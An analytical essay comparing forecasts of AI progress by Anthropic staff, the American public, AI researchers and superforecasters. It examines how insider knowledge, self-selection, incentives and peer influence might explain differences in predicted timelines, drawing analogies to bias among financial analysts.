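In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what it would be able to do by 2030. Among the staff, 91% thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the adults.

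That question was one of eight, each about a different task, starting with everyday emails. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use AI that way. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differences in expectations of AI progress to 2030"), a Korean summary of the surveys, describes how Anthropic ran them.

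| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–23 August | 9–12 August |
| Sample | Online panel, weighted to match the adult population | Internal poll of all departments, unweighted |
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of hours (people with jobs) | 75% of hours |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030 | 5% (people with jobs) | Over half |
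| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Adults could answer "don't know"; staff could not, though they could skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysts left them out. Counting them all as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%, so the published gap is, if anything, slightly too small.

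The public's answers were fairly stable. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and the implied growth rate was 5.6%. However, the panel includes only people who signed up for online surveys, so it misses adults who don't use the internet, and weighting may not correct for that.

### What the gap consists of

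The answers about people's own work are the hardest to compare, because the two groups have different jobs. A programmer and a plumber could agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still answer 80% and 10%. Much of the difference between 75% and 28% may therefore come from Anthropic employing many programmers and few tradespeople. The Nobel question avoids this problem because everyone was judging the same achievement.

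The growth figures need more care because Sacher and colleagues calculated them from answers to other questions. They asked about AI's capabilities, its adoption, how far it can work on its own, how much time it saves, and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. They then ran each person's answers through Anthropic's own economic model to get a growth rate for 2030. If these rates continued, the economy would double in about four and a half years at the staff's 17.1% and in about 13 years at the public's 5.4%.

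Sacher and colleagues found that beliefs about time savings contributed the most to the difference in growth forecasts. This is a little surprising, because the widest gap one hears about is over what AI will be able to do. The two groups may agree that AI can draft a contract today but disagree about whether it cuts four hours of work to three or to one.

People are also poor judges of the time AI saves them, as METR's early-2025 study found. Anthropic's staff may save more time than other workers, since they have better tools and more practice, but their own estimates don't show how much more.

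Company records give some support to the staff's view, and they show changes that someone who only uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has not seen. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. They also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

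Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public have had different experiences of AI, and don't seem to hold different theories of the labour market. The title of a study listed on Anthropic's *Economics* page, *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*, goes further by making a causal claim, which the August surveys can't establish. The surveys compare people who already work at Anthropic with people who mostly don't, and a company known for expecting rapid progress also attracts applicants who expect it. To separate the effect of experience from self-selection, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they joined, much as Wilmers and colleagues followed employees' output.

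It also matters that Anthropic was polling its own employees on a subject central to its business. Sacher and colleagues say they chose staff because these people build and use frontier AI every day, which is a fair reason to study them. They also stress that the answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts. But the 91% would be easier to interpret if an outside organisation had asked staff at several AI companies the same question anonymously.

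### Company staff and other experts

Comparing Anthropic's staff with the general public doesn't show what access to unreleased models adds, because most Americans also differ from the staff in training, occupation and how much they use AI. Academic computer scientists or economists who study AI would be a closer match, because they read the same papers and can use the same released products.

LEAP compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts and found no systematic differences. This suggests that working in the AI industry in general does not have a large effect on people's forecasts. It is much weaker evidence about the leading companies, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panelists worked at five of them.

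Suppose those 20 people expected AGI in 2035 on average, while everyone else on the panel, including the other 56 people from industry, expected it in 2050. The industry average would then be about 2046, only four years earlier than the rest of the panel. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 years, the difference between the industry average and that of another group of 76 people would have a standard error of about 2.4 years, so a four-year difference would not be statistically significant. LEAP's organisers could therefore miss a 15-year gap between insiders and everyone else unless they analysed the 20 separately.

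LEAP's dates for AGI are also later than the answers from Anthropic might suggest. In spring 2026, the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that experts gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All these figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Anthropic's staff were forecasting a Nobel-level discovery, which is quite different from AGI. A system could make one great discovery in chemistry years before AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at an acceptable cost, so a person could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050.

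Superforecasters as a group have no special access to AI companies, yet their date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. They were also asked about a narrower milestone, when AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. So people can reach fairly early dates from public evidence alone, and inside information probably doesn't explain all of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the American public.

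One LEAP result calls for particular caution. An earlier question asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say that a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 best matched reality. The institute reported their answers as the probability of the scenario, and later corrected this. The two numbers can differ widely, because someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 25%, even if they see almost no chance of a majority choosing it.

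#### Five groups forecasting the economy

The economic study by Karger and colleagues surveyed staff at organisations that develop frontier models as a separate group. The median respondent in each of the study's five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5% in every group. That is higher than the 2.0% typical of medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters, but far from an economic transformation.

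Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts in Karger and colleagues' study expected economic growth of only about 4%. That is far below the 17.1% that Anthropic's model derived from its staff's answers, and also below the 5.4% it derived from the answers of ordinary Americans. The two studies asked different people at different times, and few of Karger and colleagues' participants worked at AI companies. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the 17.1% comes from the model. People who expect AI to save them a great deal of time don't necessarily expect the economy to grow at the rate derived from those savings.

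The differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreements within them. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement came more from their views on AI's economic effects than from their views on the pace of progress. Suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2%, or 2.4%. An AI company employee who agrees with her about the economic effects but gives rapid progress a 60% chance forecasts 3.2%. A second economist also gives rapid progress a 20% chance but expects it to bring 17% growth, so he forecasts 5%, which is much further from her forecast than the employee's is.

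The split therefore concerns long-run economic outcomes such as growth, and does not show that people agree about when AI will reach a given ability. In the example, the employee thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the economist does, but this adds less than one percentage point to the growth forecast. Insiders and outsiders could disagree about when HLMI will arrive, and the disagreement could be almost invisible in a study of economic growth.

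### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose company staff see each new model six months before everyone else. This head start could change an answer about 2030 from no to yes only for people who expect the first Nobel-level discovery within the six months after the cut-off. To explain the whole difference between 39% and 91%, about half of American adults would have to expect the discovery in those same six months, which is hardly believable.

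A recent case suggests how much early access to a model can help a forecaster. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone at Anthropic who already knew roughly how good Mythos was would have started from a figure about twice the one LEAP's panelists had. The panel's experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, knowing about Mythos in advance gave a lead of about seven months, which ended when METR published the result.

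The pace of future progress matters far more than the starting point. If the record had kept growing at the pace the experts expected for the rest of 2026, it would have passed eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The public's forecast of 3 hours by the end of 2026 implies a date only a few months later. Yet the experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the public's was 2037. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but differences this large suggest that most people expected progress to slow down, and the public expected it to slow a great deal. Someone with private evidence that no slowdown was coming could reasonably have given a date about three years before the experts' median and ten years before the public's.

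The best reply to the objection that a head start is worth only months is that insiders may learn something about the rate of progress, and an error in the rate matters more the further away the milestone is. Suppose AGI is 24 years away at today's pace, which would match the LEAP experts' 2050. Learning that the best models are six months more advanced than they seem would move the forecast to mid-2049, while learning that progress is 10% faster than it seems would move it to about 2048. If AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, the date can move much further.

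If the pace grows continuously at a rate g per year, and D is the remaining distance measured in years at today's pace, the time left is ln(1 + gD) ÷ g. With D at 24 years:

| Growth in the pace of progress | Years until AGI | Date, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 2050 |
| 5% a year | 15.8 | 2042 |
| 10% a year | 12.2 | 2038 |
| 20% a year | 8.8 | 2035 |
| 30% a year | 7.0 | 2033 |

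Two people who agree about every existing model can thus have forecasts 15 years apart because one expects a steady pace of progress and the other expects the pace to grow by 20% a year. The LEAP experts presumably allowed for some acceleration already, so the table shows only how sensitive the dates are to it. Disagreement about acceleration could explain a difference of a decade or more between insiders and outsiders, but disagreement about the current state of AI could not.

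Insiders would struggle to detect such acceleration just by seeing models early. If the pace of progress grew by 20% a year, six more months of observation would show only about 5% more progress than a steady pace would. That gap would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between successive models. Any real advantage must come from watching how the research gets done.

#### Evidence from inside the laboratory

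Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents previously unreported company data of the kind that could justify an earlier date for transformative AI. For example, it reports that the company's average engineer now ships eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic also reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) adds that Claude writes over 80% of the code merged into the company's repository, and that the amount of code submitted rose fivefold in six months.

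An employee who watches this happen can see whether researchers test ideas sooner because of Claude, whether the extra experiments lead to better models, and whether each generation of Claude helps more with the next one than its predecessor did. A user at another company can see that Claude writes good code, but not these effects. The employee's observations bear directly on g and on the most uncertain part of the forecast, so an employee who sees a strong effect could sensibly expect HLMI to arrive many years earlier than an equally careful outsider would.

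Research can speed up by much less than eight times even when engineers produce eight times as much code. Suppose coding used to take half the time of a research project and now takes an eighth as long, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding became instant, research would only double in speed. Much of the extra code may also be less valuable than what engineers wrote when they had to choose more carefully what to write.

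A lasting speed-up of 1.8 times would still be very important, since it would cut 24 years to about 13.5. But some of that speed-up has already contributed to the recent run of new models. An outsider who extrapolates from those models includes this contribution without knowing its cause, and an insider who adds the whole speed-up to the recent trend counts the part already in the trend twice.

Insiders also see what is holding AI back. Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck on what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents write. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, agents spend 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. Anthropic reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. An employee who knows this could expect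 transformative AI later, because a laboratory can't fully automate its research while people must still decide what is worth trying. Or the employee could expect a sudden acceleration once AI learns to make those decisions, because the agents are already there and mostly idle. Access to private evidence therefore need not make everyone's forecasts earlier.

Most of these figures are now public. If they convinced the staff, they should move outsiders in the same direction, though less strongly if outsiders distrust a company's account of itself. The most valuable evidence that could still be private is a good estimate of how much AI has sped up research as a whole, and Anthropic may not have had one for long. In a comment on a blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader recalls the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saying in a podcast that better data on this was among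 his priorities for the year. The post suggests that Anthropic might have its own model of how quickly AI will advance, and that it differs substantially from public ones. The comment is second-hand and the post's suggestion is an outsider's inference, but both could be true, because a company can have a model of its future progress while knowing that the data behind it are poor.

Anthropic polled every department, so it could test part of this with the answers it already has. Researchers see far more of the evidence about acceleration than lawyers or recruiters do. If private evidence about research produces the early dates, researchers should give the earliest ones, at least until they share the details with their colleagues. Departments have little room to differ on whether a Nobel-level discovery will happen by 2030, since 91% of all staff expect one, so average dates for harder milestones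 would make a better comparison.

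## Do self-selection and incentives shift forecasts?

The staff of an AI company may expect transformative AI early for reasons unrelated to what they see at work. People who already expect it early are more likely to join (self-selection), managers and investors may welcome early forecasts (incentives), and colleagues may influence each other's views (peer influence).

Self-selection alone can produce a large gap between groups' forecasts, even when everyone is honest and equally well informed. Suppose 1,000 researchers expect HLMI in 40 years on average, and the 100 with the earliest dates, who average 20 years, leave to work on it directly. The other 900 then average about 42 years. No one has changed their mind, and a poll of all 1,000 would still give 40 years, but a poll of the 100 would give 20. A survey can avoid this bias by sampling each part of the field in proportion to its size.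 Such sampling doesn't correct for incentives or peer influence, because they change what individuals say.

### Comparisons between groups of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. The poll defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) loosely: a machine qualified if it could match or beat an average person in the majority of occupations.

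| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

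AI Impacts lists a median of 2040 for the most-cited authors too, but Müller and Bostrom's own tables give 2050, so the AGI attendees were the only group with a median that early. The ten-year difference could easily be chance, since only 29 of the most-cited authors replied. The mean dates for a 50% chance were almost identical, at 2073 for the AGI attendees and 2072 for the most-cited authors, though a few people in each group gave dates centuries away. The AGI attendees were also the most willing to reply, probably because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted their conferences. The median for all four groups together was 2040, the same as for the AGI attendees.

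A larger gap appeared in a 2018 survey of randomly chosen attendees at three conferences, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). The survey received 119 complete replies from two mainstream AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and 45 from HLAI, a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI meeting. Respondents gave the years in which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do various shares of the tasks people are paid for. The ratios below come from a regression that adjusts for job role, region of residence and gender.

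| Milestone | HLAI attendees' timelines relative to the others' | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can together do 50% of tasks | 0.69 times | 0.061 |
| AI systems can together do 90% | 0.51 times | 0.002 |
| One broadly capable system can do 90% | 0.50 times | below 0.001 |
| AI systems can together do 99% | 0.54 times | 0.002 |
| One broadly capable system can do 99% | 0.46 times | below 0.001 |

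For the four harder milestones, people at the human-level AI conference expected to wait about half as long. The gap between their 10% and 90% years was also 41% to 57% smaller, depending on the milestone. Halving every wait would also halve this gap, so the narrower ranges add little evidence that they knew more.

Neither poll shows why the groups differ. Both surveyed people who had already chosen a field, worked in it and made friends there, so the gap combines self-selection, peer influence and any real expertise. The 2018 survey offers a weak test of incentives because it compares company founders, who usually have to raise money, with people in five other roles. The other roles gave timelines 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as the founders' for the easiest milestone and 0.9 to 1.3 times as long for the hardest. None of these differences was significant at the 5% level, but with only 157 people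 across six roles, the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

In the same regression, people living in Asia gave longer timelines than people living in North America for all five milestones, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. The surveys that grouped people by where they earned their first degree found the opposite, but the result agrees with the scepticism in China that Field and colleagues heard about in 2025. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not directly test the difference between these two regions, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the Asian-educated researchers who expected the earliest dates may have been the most likely to move abroad, or those who moved may have adopted earlier dates after they arrived.

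### Who makes predictions in public

Public predictions are further self-selected, because people choose whether to make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compiled a large collection of these predictions. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median date for human-level AI among those made since 2000 as 2033 for AGI researchers (13 predictions), 2051 for other AI researchers (16), 2031 for futurists (six) and 2101 for everyone else (six).

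Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered three explanations for the 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, know more, or have joined the field because they were hopeful. Grace asked whether the shapes of the two groups' forecast curves could distinguish these explanations. Over-optimism about a project might shorten every forecast by the same fraction, self-selection might give extra weight to the early end of the wider field's curve, and expertise might rule out certain dates or produce a narrower range. In practice, all of these would give similar graphs, and all roughly fit the data.

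AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* nevertheless argues that the bias from self-selection is probably no larger than the gap of about two decades between AGI researchers and the rest of the field. This holds only if expertise does not make forecasts later. If working on AGI teaches people about obstacles, they would have given even earlier dates without that knowledge, and self-selection would have to account for more than the whole gap.

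People who expect AI late also have less reason to announce their forecasts. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. AI Impacts estimates that such effects make publicly stated dates too early by less than a decade. Michie's poll in the early 1970s included people whose views public statements tend to miss. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, 26 of the 63 people counted from that poll expected adult-level AI to take more than 50 years.

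### Who gains from an early date, and who from a late one

It is easy to assume that incentives always favour early dates. Several favour late ones, sometimes within the same organisation.

| Who | Reason to give an early date | Reason to give a late date |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Investors and talented recruits want to be part of something big that is about to happen | Lawmakers who expect HLMI soon may regulate sooner |
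| AI safety organisation | Donors and lawmakers respond to urgency | A missed date costs credibility |
| Parties to the dispute over chip exports to China | Supporters of controls can argue that even a short lead is decisive | Opponents can argue that China will have time to build its own chip industry |
| Researcher with a rival method | Backers want to see results from the new method | If today's methods will stall, funders should pay for alternatives |
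| Chinese university or state laboratory | AGI research attracts support when it serves official economic goals | Officials who put applications first may see AGI as a distraction |

Raising capital is probably the strongest of these incentives. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies that invest the most in AI often make the boldest claims about timelines, so the investment can't count as independent confirmation of the claims. A company may also spend heavily just because it fears that a competitor will get there first. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. The first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the vast majority of its panel's forecasts as falling far short of laboratory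 leaders' claims. Incentives would produce this gap, but so would self-selection, since people who doubt that AGI is possible rarely found companies to build it.

Forecast dates also appear in policy arguments. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The same submission called for tighter export controls. The date made the case for controls more urgent, though Anthropic may well have believed both the forecast and the need for controls.

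Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence and has promoted a different architecture, which learns abstract representations of the world by observing it. Someone in this position gains from predicting that language models will fall short, but not from saying that HLMI is a century away, because backers would then lose interest in the new approach too. According to Sarma and colleagues, LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer.

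None of this shows that anyone's forecast has shifted. Ege Erdil co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, so he has a commercial reason to expect automation soon. Yet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median forecast for full automation is 2040, and he gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that leaves AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a non-profit, puts that chance above 50%.

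People's suspicions about a source's incentives affect how much they believe it. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's report the biggest single reason for moving their forecast dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked why anyone had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about themselves. One good reason is that METR had less to gain from making such claims than the companies did.

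Outsiders can sometimes use a biased source without knowing how biased it is. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. The estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The forecasters thought the staff probably exaggerated, so they relied more on the growth in the estimates than on their level. If staff always report three times the true gain, a rise in the reported gain (the speedup minus 1) from 0.25 to 3 means the true gain rose from about 0.08 to 1, and both rises are twelvefold. But the surveys would overstate the growth if staff were exaggerating more as they became more enthusiastic.

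### People who leave

Former employees keep their knowledge but lose some of the incentives, and Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-documented case. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024, refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose millions of dollars in equity as a result. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates for AGI.

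| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Where he was |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Before OpenAI |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Before OpenAI |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Before OpenAI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Before OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | At OpenAI |
| February 2024 | 2027 | At OpenAI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | After OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | After OpenAI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | After OpenAI |
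| January 2026 | December 2030 | After OpenAI |

Some of these entries are rough, because the two earliest were converted from the probability he gave for 2040 and the November 2020 entry concerns a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

Even so, he had already shortened his median timeline by about 40 years before OpenAI hired him, and he shortened it by only two more around the time he joined. The job may not have caused that two-year change, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and many people outside OpenAI were also revising their dates.

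We can learn less from Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI. If the company's incentives had been holding his forecast at 2027, it should have moved later once he left, but it was still 2027 in January 2025. Over the following year, he pushed it back by more than three years. He attributed the start of this shift to an argument about the gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work, and to an apparent slowdown in pretraining. His colleague Eli Lifland, who had not worked at OpenAI, also moved his forecast later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median back by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half. News that reached them both, and the forecasting model they built together, explain these shifts better than Kokotajlo's lost equity does.

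In 2026 his forecasts moved earlier again. By April, his median for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, after METR's report, he and all his co-authors expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Part of the change since April may come from the group's decision in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to forecast what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

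A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Two years after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo was as surprised as everyone else when the group inferred from METR's findings how much AI was speeding up progress. His model forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large.

Leaving also replaces old incentives with new ones. Kokotajlo became known for *AI 2027* and now leads an organisation whose work gets more attention when AGI looks close. But he published later dates throughout 2025, and newspapers reported them as a retreat. One person's record can't show how much these incentives matter, and people who leave and then publish forecasts are unusual. An engineer who concludes that AGI is 50 years off and takes a job at a bank has little reason to write about it. Better evidence would come from asking everyone who left several AI companies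 in a given year for their forecasts, soon after they left.

### Colleagues

Lifland has acknowledged, as few forecasters do, that his peers influenced his forecast. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI and AI safety were biased or selected towards them. In 2024 he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, and he recalls doing so at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Peers also influenced Kokotajlo, but towards slower progress. When he estimated how fast AI's help with coding was growing, he chose a slower rate than the raw survey data suggested, partly out of respect for Lifland and another researcher.

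Listening to colleagues is sensible when they have evidence, but an outsider may then count the same evidence many times. If the errors in 20 colleagues' forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of those forecasts is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, so a dozen matching forecasts from these groups may represent only a few separate judgments.

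### How economists separated knowledge from incentive

Financial analysts face much the same problem as AI company staff, since the people closest to a company often know the most about it and have the most to gain from praising it. Economists have found it easier to separate the effects of knowledge and incentives because they can check forecasts against quarterly company earnings and annual government growth figures.

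In a 2008 paper, Kee-Hong Bae, René Stulz and Hongping Tan compared earnings forecasts by analysts living in a company's country with forecasts by analysts living elsewhere. Across 32 countries, the local analysts were more accurate, even after adjusting for differences between companies and between analysts. Their advantage was larger where companies disclosed less. This is convincing evidence that local analysts had better information, because local knowledge should matter most when outsiders have little to read.

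In 1999, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied how incentives affect stock analysts' recommendations, using American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had sold them did worse over the following year than shares recommended by analysts at other banks, by about 18 percentage points after adjusting for company size. This happened even though the selling bank had examined the company's books, so its analysts ought to have known more. To test whether these banks simply had worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. The clients did worse at 12 of 14 banks.

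In a 2003 study of how forecasters are rewarded, Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages from 1983 to 2000 and recorded who moved to more or less prestigious firms. Accuracy helped an analyst's career, but among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers did better. For analysts covering companies whose shares their own employer had underwritten, optimism mattered more and accuracy less.

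Official forecasters also face pressure to please their employers. In a 2011 study of 33 countries, Jeffrey Frankel found that government forecasts overestimated economic growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 two years ahead and 1.8 three years ahead. The bias was larger in booms and in eurozone countries, whose governments had to show that they would meet deficit limits. Chile, which gets the key assumptions behind its budget from independent expert panels, avoided the bias.

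No one has run an equivalent study of AI forecasts. The bank comparison would be the easiest to copy. Staff at two AI companies would forecast how both companies' next models will score on a set of tests, and a third party would keep the forecasts sealed until the models came out. Suppose staff miss their own company's scores by an average of 5 points, with forecasts that average 4 points too high, and miss the rival's scores by 8 points, with forecasts that average 1 point too high. The smaller misses would show that they know more about their own company's models, and the 3-point difference in overestimation would show a bias towards their employer. To test whether rewards or sincere hope cause that bias, the researchers could promise anonymity to a random half of the staff, since rewards should have less effect on people whose names no one will see.

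Repeating Hong and Kubik's study would be much harder because it requires named forecasts from thousands of people, a record of how those forecasts turned out, and the jobs each person held afterwards. LEAP has only 20 industry panelists at the leading companies, and perhaps a few of them change jobs in a year.

Frankel found that officials' forecasts were slightly too optimistic one year ahead and more than four times as far off three years ahead. Similarly, a group of AI forecasters with almost no bias on next year's benchmarks could still predict HLMI years too early, so a study of AI forecasts would have to score the same people at several horizons.

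## Does optimism about AI explain early dates?

People can expect transformative AI soon without expecting it to turn out well. *AI 2027* forecasts an early date, and in one of its two endings AI kills almost everyone. Hope could still lead to earlier forecasts if people who want HLMI persuade themselves that it is close. For this to explain the regional gap, researchers educated in Asia would have to be more hopeful than others, and hope would have to make forecasts much earlier.

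### Hopes and fears by region

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives the median for each outcome, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| First degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
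| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

The Asian-educated group was somewhat more hopeful, but no less worried about catastrophe. On a separate question, its median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10%, compared with 5% for North Americans and Europeans. Optimism alone would not explain the higher figure, and the two answers fit better with a group that expects AI to have large effects, good or bad.

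The difference between 10% and 5% may be smaller than it looks, because people favour round numbers, and the median can double when one person in ten answers differently. Grace and colleagues used three versions of the extinction question. The median was 10% in the version where 51% of all respondents gave 10% or more, and 5% in the version where 41% did.

Early dates could also raise the extinction figure by themselves, since people answered this question without being told to assume that HLMI will exist. One version covered the next 100 years. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally pessimistic about HLMI, and both think it would bring a 10% chance of extinction. Ana is almost certain that HLMI will arrive within a century, so she answers 10%. Ben gives that a 71% chance, so he answers 7%.

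Researchers in industry were almost as optimistic as the Asian-educated group, with medians of 12.75% for extremely good outcomes and 30% for good ones. If optimism leads to earlier forecasts, industry researchers should expect HLMI sooner than academics do. The published comparisons of HLMI dates for 2023 cover region, citations and time in the field, but not type of employer. In the 2019 survey, forecast dates did not differ significantly by workplace, which is weak evidence that optimism does not explain early dates.

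### Public attitudes

Surveys of the general public show larger regional differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a spring 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half said AI products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In China, 78% thought AI would save them time, compared with 56% across all the countries.

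Some of this enthusiasm may come from experience with AI. In a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than 80% of employees in China and India said they regularly used AI at work. In most North American and European countries, about half did. The survey was online, though, and in emerging economies such surveys tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people.

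A country's experts can have very different views of AI from its public, so researchers educated in Asia may not share their home countries' optimism, and that optimism may not be why they expect HLMI early. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

| Expect AI to have a positive effect on | US public | AI experts in the US |
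|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |

The experts' views differed from the public's by 40 to 50 percentage points, so public opinion would have been a poor guide to them. The comparison is imperfect because Pew chose experts by where they live, and some of them presumably have Asian degrees. It is also hard to say which country's public opinion should apply to the Asian-educated researchers in the timeline surveys, since most of them worked outside Asia in 2019.

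The Ipsos question also concerns a much smaller change than HLMI. Someone can expect a translation app to transform daily life by 2028 and still think machines will never do every job. Attitudes toward AI also vary within Asia. In India, concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only two.

### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

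Supporters of a candidate usually expect that candidate to win. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that this doesn't prove that wishes shaped the predictions. Some people may have warmed to the candidate they thought would win, or the same information may have shaped both their preference and their prediction. Similarly, a researcher impressed by current AI may conclude that HLMI is near and that it will be useful, without either belief causing the other.

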